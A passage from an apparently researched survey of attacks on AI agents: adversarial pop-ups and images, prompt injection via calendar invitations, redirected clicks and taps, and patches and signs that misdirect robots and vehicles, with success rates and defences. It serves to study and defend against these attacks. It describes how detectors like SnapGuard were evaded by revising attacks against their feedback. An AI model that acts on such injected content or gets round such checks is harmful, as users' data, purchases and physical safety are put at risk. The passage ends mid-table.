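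A detector called SnapGuard cut the pop-ups' success rates against the two agents to 24.3% and 15.9%. But the rates rose to 78.3% and 80.6% when the attacker used SnapGuard's feedback to revise the pop-ups' wording and appearance. Averaged over all the defences, revised pop-ups succeeded about 92% of the time against each agent. Another detector, which the researchers retrained on their own pop-ups, stopped every attack but also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the other.

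These rates probably overstate the danger on a real website. Each pop-up appeared over a picture of a website instead of a working site, so its button may have been the only useful thing to click. Typing any text into the fake sign-in page also counted as a completed attack.

### Fake dialogs and messages on phones

Android keeps apps separate, so an ordinary attacker cannot add hidden elements to another app's screen. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile Probe*, tested two other ways in. One was text that anyone can send or publish, such as an email or a product description. The other was a fake dialog inside an unofficial copy of an app, which assumes that the user has already installed the attacker's software. (Overlays that appear after the agent has captured the screen exploit a different weakness, covered in the next section.)

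Their system, MobileProbe, first watches an agent carry out a task normally and chooses a point on the agent's route for the attack. It then revises the attack after each failure, for up to 15 trials per task. The researchers tested it on 83 cases across 12 apps, using simulated phones. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when all methods used the injection points MobileProbe chose.

| Agent | Fixed templates from earlier benchmarks (%) | MobileProbe (%) |
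|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a smaller model that locates buttons | 8.0 | 86.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, an open model for phones | 34.5 | 85.1 |

With the fixed templates, Gemini looked much safer than GUI-Owl. That advantage disappeared once the attacker could revise the text.

A fixed attack location can distort the comparison in the other direction, making GUI-Owl look safer than it is. When a security expert chose where to put each attack, GUI-Owl never reached it in 22.9% of cases and Gemini in 13.3%, largely because GUI-Owl was worse at navigating. Placing attacks along each agent's own route reduced these rates to 6.0% for GUI-Owl and 4.8% for Gemini.

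The 85% figures combine several kinds of success. A fake dialog succeeded if the agent tapped "Accept", whether or not anything harmful followed, and this happened in 88.9% to 95.7% of cases. The text attacks succeeded in 78.0% to 81.8% of cases. For these, a program checked the state of the phone, and a language model could also count a run as a success if the agent tried to comply but lacked the skill to finish.

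Some of the text attacks were meant only to stop the agent from completing the user's task, so a failed task counted as a successful attack. The agents failed 43% to 74% of their tasks even without an attack, so some of these successes may have been ordinary failures.

Jin and colleagues also tested attacks that were not meant to stop the task. When one succeeded on a task that the agent could normally complete, Gemini still finished the task 68.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for GUI-Owl. A more capable agent may therefore give its user less reason to suspect an attack.

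### How a slightly altered image can mislead a model

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that a model misreads it. The model converts the picture into numbers before interpreting it. Many pixel changes, each too small for a person to notice, can together change those numbers a great deal. Researchers usually write the alteration like this:

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, δ is the change and x′ is the altered image. The condition on the right means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 5, a value of 100 can become anything from 95 to 105. A larger ε gives the attacker more control but makes the change easier to see.

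Within that limit, the attacker looks for a δ that brings the model's output as close as possible to the one they want. If they have the model's weights, they can calculate which changes help. Otherwise, they can prepare the image on a different model and hope it also works on the target, an effect researchers call transfer. A later section covers patches aimed at robots' cameras, which rely on the same idea.

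### Competing with the other products on a page

A seller who alters a product photograph controls only a small part of the page, but the photograph has to make the agent choose that product over others that may suit the user better. The shop may also show different competitors on the next visit or renumber the products, so an image prepared to make the model answer "click 3" may not work.

Han and colleagues designed WebMirage, published in October 2026, to handle these changes. They call positions that serve the same purpose, such as the places in a product grid, "role slots". While preparing an image, they varied the competing products and moved the attacker's product between slots, updating its number each time. They also focused on the part of the model's answer that the action parser keeps. Ignoring the explanation, which the parser discards, raised the attack's average success rate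 from 70.4% to 91.9%.

The researchers tested the attack on 2,250 tasks: 1,710 on 13 public websites and 540 in a sandbox shop. On the public sites, they replaced the image only in their own browser, so no real customer saw it. They kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without an attack and in which it chose an item other than the attack's target, so every successful attack changed the agent's choice.

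WebMirage averaged 91.9% across four agent set-ups, compared with 17.4% for Chameleon, the strongest earlier method. The comparison somewhat favours WebMirage because the researchers replaced Chameleon's original goal, a fixed navigation command, with a click on a fixed number. Both averages also come from page arrangements the researchers had used to prepare the images.

The attack still worked well on new arrangements. For SeeAct, one of the agents, the success rate fell by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of website. In a harder test, four products suited the request, and both the competitors and the attacker's position changed. WebMirage succeeded 80.0% of the time at the largest change in position. Chameleon's success rate never exceeded 12.5% on new arrangements.

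The success rate depended more on the size of the image. It averaged 62.8% when the image filled 2% of the screenshot and 97.4% when it filled 10%. Doubling the smallest tested limit on pixel changes also raised the success rate, from 73.2% to 93.8%.

SeeAct chose the attacker's item in 90.0% of the public-site tasks and completed the resulting purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%. Most of the remaining runs stopped because of login requirements, pages that failed to load or pop-ups that blocked progress.

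These results depend on the researchers' white-box access while preparing the images. Without further changes, the images worked on closely related models 81.2% to 93.5% of the time, but on models from other families only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time. An attacker would therefore need to know roughly which model an agent uses. All the models were fairly small and open, and most date from 2024 or earlier. The study did not include agents that click by screen coordinates.

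Most of the defences that Han and colleagues tested had little effect. The last column shows the share of tasks the agent still got right when there was no attack. This share starts at 100% because of how the researchers selected the tasks.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Accuracy without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| JPEG compression of product images | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Blurring of product images | 82.5 | 100.0 |
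| Strong random noise on product images | 45.7 | 58.5 |
| WebSentinel, which looks for injected text | 86.5 | 98.6 |
| Consistency check on image descriptions | 90.5 | 92.5 |
| WebGuard, which rates the risk of each action | 91.9 | 100.0 |

WebSentinel had no injected text to find, and WebGuard saw an ordinary click on a product.

Random identifiers worked much better against the attack. In SeeAct's retail tasks, they cut the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but they also cut accuracy without an attack from 100% to 15.9%. In Choi and colleagues' tests, random identifiers barely affected newer models' accuracy on page listings. The older models in this study apparently could not use the unfamiliar labels reliably. Training could fix that, but a model that handles random labels well might also become easier to attack again, a question Han and colleagues leave open.

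### From an influenced answer to a changed computer

WebMirage needed only one click on an item similar to what the user wanted. Getting an agent to open a terminal and run a particular command is harder. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tried to do this with an image patch on a technical web page. The commands included ones to copy a private key, delete course notes and stop a network service.

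They tested five open systems on 120 cases each, preparing every patch on the model they then attacked. They measured success in three ways: whether the model produced the target text, whether the parser recognised the intended action, and whether the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted.

| Model in the agent | Target text (%) | Parsed action (%) | Changed environment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
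| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| All 600 cases | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

The attacks failed for different reasons. Aguvis often produced explanations or malformed commands that the parser could not use. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page without acting, and UI-TARS clicked in the wrong place or repeated itself. The two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task. Even a correctly parsed command could fail because the wrong window was active, the steps ran in the wrong order, or the agent lacked permission.

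These rates are not interchangeable, since UI-TARS was the most vulnerable system by the first measure and the least vulnerable by the last. A study that reported only target text would exaggerate the immediate danger, while one that reported only changed environments would miss that a quarter of the attacks led to actions.

Liu, Sun and colleagues describe the target-text rate as an offline measure and the other two as results from live runs. On a live page, cropping and compression can alter the patch before it reaches the model. The drop from 84.5% to 47.0% therefore includes losses from moving to a real page as well as losses at the parser.

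The final 20.3% is not a general estimate of the risk. All the users' ordinary tasks already involved opening a terminal, which probably helped the attacker. But the patches were very sensitive to position. In a separate check, a patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at its original position and in none of 96 trials when the researchers moved it. WebMirage's images, which were prepared for changing pages, worked much better when their position changed.

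A successful attack could be easy to miss. In one run, the agent copied the target file for the attacker and then went back to installing the program its user had requested.

### Closed frontier models

WebMirage and AgentHijack both required the target model's weights, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release for their leading models. We therefore cannot use the attacks' success rates to estimate how often GPT or Claude would fail. WebMirage transferred poorly between model families, which suggests that an image prepared on an open model would rarely work on either without changes.

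*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested closed models directly, giving each one 100 questions about images of documents. The attacker wanted the model to make an unrelated tool call with exactly the right name and arguments. The researchers compared readable text, which they revised after each failure, with altered images prepared on open models. The table gives the best result from three methods of altering images.

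| Model | Readable text, revised (%) | Altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 | 10 |

Revising the wording again accounted for most of the attack's success on the more resistant models. The researchers' initial wording succeeded 4% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and 6% on GPT-5.5. Text that nearly matched the colour of the page never worked on either model, though it worked 77% of the time on Gemini. A person could probably have seen the text in the images that worked on Claude or GPT.

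These rates count the tool calls that models produced, but no tool ran. The images were part of the user's message, whereas an agent's screenshots often arrive as tool results. Chen, Tsai and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker in tool results, but they did not test this.

The researchers tested a simulated version of the personal assistant OpenClaw, connected to a public chat channel. The attacker wanted the assistant to overwrite one of the configuration files it reads every time it starts. Text messages alone never worked on GPT-5.5, but a message combined with an image worked in 90% of cases. They also used such an image to make a real OpenClaw agent download and run a script.

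Altered images work much better on closed models when the attacker only wants the model to misrecognise something. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered eight photographs of well-known historical events and asked models whether the photographs were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in all of them. The researchers prepared the images on public models, without access to these three models.

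Their explanation is that different models represent basic visual features in similar ways, so an image that misleads one is likely to mislead another, whereas an exact tool call depends much more on the details of a particular model. Getting a model to give a specific wrong answer is still harder than getting it to make a mistake. When shown altered photographs of public figures, four models failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22% to 54%.

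Newer models have the same weakness. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 66.7% on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. This rate measures what the models perceived in the images, not what an agent did afterwards.

An attacker could manipulate a shopping agent just by making it mistake one kettle for another. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues show an assistant recommending the attacker's choice from a set of watches. An agent with permission to buy might act on such a recommendation, but testing this would require an experiment like WebMirage's on a closed model, with success measured by what the browser clicked. Zhang and colleagues also found that images with prominent text were harder to disguise, so the product name and price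 that usually appear beside a picture on a shopping page might protect the agent.

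## Screens that change between the decision and the click

In action rebinding, an agent chooses the correct click for the screen it last observed, but the screen changes before the click, which then lands on the wrong target. The attack works without prompt injection because the agent acts as though the screen had not changed.

The same mistake occurs in file handling, where programmers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use error. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard case, in which a program with special privileges checks the file at a certain path, then opens whatever is at that path. Because a path is only a name, someone can make it point to a different file between the two steps, and the program then opens a file it never checked. The program can avoid this by getting a reference to the file itself at the start and using it for every later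 step. Alternatively, the operating system can combine the check and the use into one operation, so that nothing can happen between them.

An agent checks the screen by taking a screenshot and uses what it saw when it clicks, but the screen can change in between. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) had already described this mismatch in computer-use agents. It also called such an agent a "confused deputy", a program that someone without authority tricks into misusing the authority it has.

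### When a changed screen counts as a violation

If the harness captures the screen at t₁ and clicks at t₂, the observation-to-action gap is:

Δ = t₂ − t₁

Most screen changes during the gap are harmless. A violation occurs only if the element at the chosen point p differs between the two moments:

E(p, t₁) ≠ E(p, t₂)

This definition simplifies one from Xu (2026), *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, which also requires the attacker to control the new element. Read literally, that requirement would exclude the earlier example in which a tap meant for a notes app landed on a shop's purchase button. The attacker chose that button but didn't control it, because it belonged to an honest shop.

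Jiang and colleagues use a broader condition, which compares the element or value an action refers to when the agent decides and when it acts. It covers an agent that decides to buy a ticket at $500 and clicks the same "Buy" button after the price has risen to $700.

Both kinds of failure can happen without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues show an advertisement on the Forbes homepage that loads late and covers the spot where an agent was about to click. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) estimates from screen changes that 17.4% of one agent's steps on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, were out of date by the time the agent performed them.

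### Redirected taps on Android

In a study that first appeared in January 2026 and has been accepted by the security conference CCS, Qian and colleagues tested six open-source Android agents on 15 tasks, including sending a text message, installing an app and making a purchase. The attacker's app looked ordinary and had no dangerous permissions, but it switched to another app while the agent was deciding.

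Qian and colleagues redirected single actions successfully 100% of the time on all six agents, though they do not give the number of attempts. The attacks completed full tasks less reliably, succeeding in 80 of 88 combinations of agent and task, excluding two that the agents did not support. The researchers also chained redirected actions into longer attacks and got past confirmation screens in some trials.

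They measured the gap on five of the agents. The averages ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task.

Part of the problem is that Android delivers a tap to whatever is at the given coordinates, and the agents had no way to tie it to a particular app. Developers favour coordinates because they work in almost any app, including those whose elements lack usable labels. Some of the agents chose an element from a structured listing but then tapped the coordinates of its centre, so the tap could still land on the wrong app if the screen had changed.

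The other cause is the time the model spends reasoning. Qian and colleagues argue that safety measures that make an agent reason longer also give an attacker more time. This follows from the definition of the gap, but they did not compare the same agent with and without such a measure. Extra reasoning might still be worthwhile if it prevents enough other attacks.

For the attack to work, the user has to install the malicious app and direct the agent to it, and the attacker has to know where the target button will appear on that kind of phone.

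### Desktop results that depend on where a model clicks

Xu measured an average gap of 6.51 seconds on ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu then tested three kinds of attack, each on three models. The table shows the share of trials in which each attack succeeded. An attack succeeded if the click reached the attacker's overlay or window or, for the invisible layer, if the click sent the order to the attacker's address.

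| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Qwen3.6-plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay covering the whole screen | 66.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Hidden window that comes forward over the button | 100.0 | 57.8 | 0.0 |
| Invisible layer over a web page | 100.0 | 91.1 | 100.0 |

GPT-4o's 57.8% and Qwen's 0% reflect where the models clicked and don't show that either noticed anything. Xu had positioned the window where Claude usually clicked. GPT-4o tended to click lower, so only some of its clicks hit the window, and Qwen's clicks fell just below it. Xu expects an attacker who adjusted the window to each model to succeed nearly every time, but did not test this.

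Two smaller overlays never captured a click from Claude. One was a banner in the corner, far from where the agent was clicking. The other was a dialog in the middle of the screen, and in most of those trials the agent reported that it could not proceed. An agent that had only the earlier screenshot could not have known about the dialog. Xu's summary also lists the overlays as visible when the agent looked, although the description has them appearing afterwards. The overlay results are therefore poor evidence about timing.

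The hidden window is a much cleaner test because the agent's screenshot showed only the real checkout page. But all 45 trials per model used variations of that one page, so the 100% success rate against Claude shows that the attack was reliable on that page and is little evidence of how often an attacker could arrange the same conditions elsewhere.

The invisible layer barely depends on timing. Since nobody can see it, it would presumably work just as well if it were added before the agent took its screenshot. It would also intercept a person's click.

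### What the agent adds to the attacker's power

Xu assumes the attacker can already run code in the user's desktop session, and considers this a modest requirement because a malicious program or a compromised browser extension could provide it. But code running there can usually read the user's files, and on many Linux desktops it can also move the mouse and type. The agent in the study used an ordinary automation library to click, and an attacker's program could probably use it too. An attacker who could raise a window over "Place Order" might therefore have been able to press the button without the agent's help.

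The agent does make such an attack harder to notice. Most people would stop if a red window about a $9,999 transfer replaced the order button, but an agent that has already decided where to click does not look again. The record may also mislead an investigator, because Claude consistently reported that it had clicked "Place Order". These effects help an attacker who already controls the session, but they don't give the attacker any more access.

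An agent adds much more to an attacker's abilities on Android, where an app without the relevant permissions cannot send a text message, take a photograph or press buttons in another app. The agent can do these things for its user, and an attacker who redirects its taps can use that ability. The attacker's app needs no malicious code, and none of the 67 scanners on the malware-checking service VirusTotal flagged Qian and colleagues' version. Their study is therefore the strongest evidence that agents create a new risk.

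A browser attack needs the least access. Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only a web page or advertisement that the agent visits. The attacker can also affect less, because the click usually stays within content they already control. A dishonest shop, for example, could display $500 and charge $700 without having to time a change to the page. The researchers recorded whether an action applied to the wrong target or value, but did not measure how much harm followed.

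### Clicking elements instead of coordinates

Tying a click to a particular element instead of a point on the screen should stop many redirected clicks. If the element has moved, the click follows it, and if the element has disappeared, the click normally fails. Jiang and colleagues tested this on ten open-source agents that can use a browser, with nine constructed pages and five real websites.

| What changed after the agent looked | Cases | Three agents that click elements | Seven agents that click coordinates |
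|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, such as a pop-up or a rotating advertisement | 5 | Resisted all | Failed all |
| Information, such as a price or remaining stock | 7 | Failed all | Failed all |
| Validity, such as an expiring login code | 2 | Failed all | Failed all |

Here too, a structured view of the page was not enough. The agent Midscene received one but clicked by coordinates, and it failed all the layout cases.

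Element-bound clicks cannot help with a changed price, because the agent still presses the right button but does so based on the old price. Including the user's maximum price in the purchase request would help if the shop honoured it, but an attacker who runs the shop would have no reason to do so.

The failures in the lower two rows vary in seriousness. On two of the real websites, the agent only had to report a stock or Bitcoin price that updated every few seconds, and its answer counted as a failure if the price had changed by then. A person reading the price aloud could fail in the same way. The constructed cases in which an agent buys above the user's limit are better evidence of an unintended action.

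### Whether faster models solve the problem

A shorter gap gives an attacker less time, but models are not close to eliminating it. In *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) timed a fast model on a very simple task, pressing whichever of three keys a prompt specified. The median time from the prompt's appearance to the key press was about 0.57 seconds. This is roughly a seventh of the shortest average gap in the Android study, but Xu points out that a desktop can display a new window in tens of milliseconds.

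Attackers can also change a screenshot before the model receives it. Some phone agents run on a computer, which has the phone save a screenshot to shared storage and then collects it. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) showed that another app could alter the saved image before the computer collected it. Four of the five agent frameworks tested were vulnerable, even though the time between saving and collection was much shorter than a model typically takes to decide. The attack is almost the same as the old file-handling error. Unlike action rebinding, it changes what the agent sees.

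An agent can respond before its deadline and still miss its target if it acts on an old screenshot. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) asked agents to click a moving balloon. In one test, the agent always met the deadline but never hit the balloon, because it aimed at the position in its first screenshot. When the researchers kept the response time the same but took the position from the latest screenshot, the agent hit the balloon every time.

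### Checking the screen again before acting

The harness can take a new screenshot just before it clicks. Xu's version compares the new screenshot with the old one around the intended click, then compares the rest of the screen and the list of open windows. If the differences are large enough, it cancels the action. The check adds less than 0.1 seconds.

With Claude as the agent, the defense intercepted all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen (135 overlays and 45 hidden windows that came forward). It intercepted one of the 45 attacks that used an invisible layer, and only because of an unrelated animation in the browser. The defense compares screenshots, so it cannot detect a change that alters no pixels. Xu suggests also checking the page's underlying code, but did not build such a check.

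Xu also reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack. With so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. At that rate, an agent that makes dozens of clicks in a task would stop often.

Su and colleagues later reproduced Xu's check and tested it on 49 web tasks with frequently changing pages. The check reduced one agent's success rate from 39.5% to 33.3% and another's from 34.7% to 32.0%. It could not distinguish a routine refresh from a change that made the click wrong. Some of the decline may be due to chance, since the researchers ran each task only three times. The check did not hurt performance on the OSWorld tasks, where screens are mostly static. But websites change constantly, so 30 desktop trials with little on-screen change were a poor guide to how much the check would reduce success on the web.

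Su and colleagues' system, NightWatch, uses a small model to watch the screen continuously. It can interrupt the agent's reasoning, cancel an outdated action or tell the agent that a page has finished loading. On the changing web pages, it raised the first agent's success rate to 44.2% and left the second's at 34.7%. Su and colleagues did not test it against an attacker. It would probably miss an invisible layer, because it relies on what the screen looks like.

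*Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) combines an image check of the click target with a text check of the agent's stated reason for clicking. The text check can catch a dangerous intention even when the button looks harmless. According to Xu, however, the method needs a list of acceptable targets and intentions for each deployment, and it checks whether the original choice made sense, not whether the screen has changed since.

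For browsers, Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that records changes to a page's structure, text and layout while the agent is deciding. If it records a relevant change before the agent acts, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They added it to an OpenAI sample agent and ran each of their 14 attack cases ten times. All 14 had succeeded against the unprotected agent, but none succeeded with the monitor. A warning in the agent's prompt about changing pages made no difference.

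The monitor still leaves about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click. Jiang and colleagues estimate the risk with a simple model. Suppose the agent's deciding time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds, and the remaining gap is w. If w is shorter than b − a, an attacker who has to choose a moment in advance succeeds with a probability of at most:

p = w / (b − a)

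The agent's decision time varied over a range of about five seconds, which gives a limit of 2.6%. In two sets of 1,000 trials, the attacks succeeded twice in one and three times in the other.

The formula shows that this protection depends on unpredictable timing as well as speed. An agent that always took the same time to decide would be much easier to attack, even if the remaining gap were short. Dong and colleagues describe the reaction times in their experiments as nearly constant, so faster models could lose some of this protection if their timing also becomes more regular.

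Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other routine updates on ordinary websites can trigger the monitor and cause unnecessary pauses, but they did not measure how often this happens. An attacker could also change a page repeatedly to stop the agent from finishing its task.

### What to do when the check fails

An agent that cancels a click still has to decide what to do next. Running the model again on the new screen creates another gap between the decision and the click. Chen and Wang compared rerunning the model with keeping the original action and with updating only the click position or the text to type. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials for one model, Qwen3.8-27B.

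| Change on the screen | Keep the original action | Run the model again | Update only the position or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again worked when the screen changed once and then stayed still. When the balloon kept moving, the second decision was also out of date. At the lower speed, the agent always failed after rerunning the model, though it would always have succeeded without the rerun. Updating took about a thousandth of a second.

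Fast updates also have limits. Chen and Wang wrote a separate update method for each task, and none can help when the correct action has changed, such as when a trading signal switches from buy to sell. They also did not include an attacker, who might show a convincing copy of the target for the update to follow.

A complete solution would make the check and the click a single operation, as operating systems do for files. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept a click with a condition, such as the identity and position of the intended button, and perform the click only if the condition still holds. Current browsers do not offer agents this option. On a phone, the operating system would similarly have to deliver a tap only to the app the agent had seen.

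## Robots, vehicles and household devices

Physical actions can cause harm that nobody can undo, such as a collision, whereas a user can often return a shopping agent's wrong order. Robots and vehicles receive much of their input through cameras, so an attacker may only need to place something in the camera's view. Whether a physical action is safe also depends on the surroundings. Opening a window is harmless while the owner is at home, but it may let in a burglar when the owner is away.

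How an attack works depends on the machine's design. In one design, a language model looks at the scene and issues a command in words, such as "stop", which conventional software carries out. In the other, a vision-language-action model outputs movements directly, so there may be no readable plan for anyone to check. (Users who talk a robot into doing harm are a different kind of attacker, because they control its instructions.)

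### Signs that misdirect cars and drones

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, tested the first design in *CHAI*. They placed readable signs in the scene to change the commands that a model gave to vehicles and drones. They assume an attacker who can put up a sign but cannot touch the vehicle or its software. The attacker knows the developer's prompt but not the model's weights, and can test signs on the model in advance.

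The researchers chose the words on each sign first and then its colours. The words mattered more than the colours in a drone-landing test with GPT-4o. Signs with badly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time, even in carefully chosen colours. Signs with well-chosen words succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% in the best ones.

The researchers tested three systems. One picks a roof for a drone's emergency landing, and another, CloudTrack, finds and follows an object the user describes. The third, DriveLM, asks a model a series of questions about a road scene before choosing a driving action. The researchers also drove a small robotic car through a university building with another vehicle blocking its way. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The first three rows give results for images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

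| Test | GPT-4o, no sign (%) | GPT-4o, sign (%) | InternVL, no sign (%) | InternVL, sign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| CloudTrack | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| DriveLM | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Small car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Small car, sign beside the route | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

InternVL, a small open model, often gave the attacker's answer even when there was no sign. In the DriveLM test, the sign therefore raised the rate of that answer by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never made this mistake without a sign, so the signs caused nearly all of its errors.

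The figures for the small car count the commands the models gave in response to photographs from its camera, not actual collisions. A simulated landing test measured where the drone landed. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs with a sign.

GPT-4o's explanations show that it had noticed the danger. In one case, it read the sign and noted that the car could hit something, but told the car to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. A separate program that compared the stated hazard with the command might have caught the contradiction.

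Some of the signs gave false information instead of commands. The landing sign made a false claim about the roof, and in the CloudTrack test, lettering on a civilian car made it look like a police car. The lettering might also fool a person, so that result is weaker evidence of a flaw specific to AI.

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But in tests by Chen, Tsai and colleagues, attacks using readable text in images still often worked on GPT-5.5, so the problem probably remains.

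Making vehicles ignore all text would stop these attacks, but it would also stop a car from responding to a road worker's sign. Requiring proof of who wrote an instruction is practical in a household, where the authorised people are known, but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the machine has to judge whether an instruction makes sense given its situation and mission. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, an article about the study, the group plans to work on authentication and on checks like these.

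### A calendar invitation that opens the windows

An attacker can also cause a physical action from a distance. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants by sending the user a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The assistant read the title when the user asked about upcoming events. Later in the conversation, after the user said something ordinary such as "thank you", it opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights.

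Gemini had a safeguard that should have made this difficult, because its calendar agent cannot start the agent that controls home devices. But a central model coordinates Gemini's specialised agents and receives the calendar agent's output. The instructions in the invitation therefore reached the central model, which can start the home agent.

The attacker needed only the victim's email address, as long as the victim's calendar settings accepted the invitation. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 kinds of attack, several of which affected only data or apps. They tested the attacks on their own accounts and did not report success rates.

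They also rated the risk of each attack by combining its likely impact with how easy it would be to carry out. They rated opening the windows as critical, and switching on the boiler or the lights as high. The "likelihood" in these ratings reflects the skill, equipment and time an attacker would need, not how often such attacks happen or succeed.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In a statement that June, Google said it had deployed defences to all users: more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for prompt injection. Google also called the techniques "theoretical" in the statement, although the researchers had recorded videos of them working.

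Asking the user to confirm each action seems well suited to stopping this attack, because few people would approve opening a window when they had only asked about their meetings. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a set of defences they proposed would reduce the window attack's risk from critical to medium. They based this estimate on how much harder they expected the attack to become, rather than on a new round of attacks.

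### Patches that make a robot fail

An image with no readable message can cause a robot that runs on a vision-language-action model to fail. Attackers can use a patch, a printed pattern that misleads the model in the same way as an altered photograph. The patch can be visible to people, but it has to keep working as the lighting and the camera's view change.

Most of these attacks only try to make the robot fail. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) placed a printed patch in front of a real robot arm running the open model OpenVLA-7B, to which they had white-box access. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per task in each condition.

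An attacker may be able to disrupt a robot without access to its model's weights. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a patterned ball with a radius of 3 cm using only the outputs of two models, π0 and RDT. They then put a 3D-printed version in front of a real two-armed robot. Average success across five tasks, including gripping a roller and picking up two bottles, fell from 60.2% to 28.4% with π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% with RDT.

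Both real-robot tests compared the attack with an unobstructed scene. Robots can also fail because something unfamiliar is in view, so it is hard to tell how much the pattern itself contributed to the failures. In simulated tests from *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025), a patch of random noise raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 25% to 47%, while a purpose-made patch raised it to 100%. The pattern clearly matters, but an ordinary printed picture would have been a useful control in the real-robot tests.

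Xu, Koh and colleagues noticed that many of the patterns looked a little like a robot arm. They suggest that the models rely too heavily on the arm's appearance because the arm is visible in nearly every training image.

A failed task isn't necessarily dangerous. A robot that stops before picking up a bottle may be safer than one that finishes the job by swinging the bottle past someone's head. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier research for treating every failure as a safety problem.

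### Choosing the movement or the object

An attacker who can choose what a robot does is more worrying than one who can only make it fail. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed natural-looking patches to make robots do something specific, such as stay still or move forward. They tested the patches on OpenVLA and π0-FAST in LIBERO, a widely used simulation of household-style tasks.

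The study's "attack success rate" counts failed tasks, whether or not the robot made the chosen movement. OpenVLA failed 86.0% of the time with a patch that the researchers designed without access to its weights, compared with 39.5% with an ordinary picture in the same place and 23.5% without a patch.

A second measure, "attack precision", is the average share of a robot's steps that match the attacker's chosen action. For patches meant to freeze OpenVLA, it was 82.0% with white-box access and 67.3% with black-box access. But the robot also stayed still in 25.0% of its steps without a patch, so the patches account for only part of those figures. The black-box attack needed a very large number of model queries, which a manufacturer could limit or notice.

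The researchers demonstrated the attack on a real Franka arm doing one task, putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back. They also made the arm move forward when it should not have. These demonstrations show that an attacker can choose a real robot's movement, but they do not show how reliably the attack works.

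In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to choose which object the robot would mishandle. Using white-box access to one model, FastWAM, they designed a patch and placed it under an object in the LIBERO simulation. They used the same patch, unchanged, on four other models. The table shows the average share of tasks each model completed, with 400 trials per condition.

| Model | No patch (%) | Random patch (%) | Patch designed on FastWAM (%) |
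|---|---|---|---|
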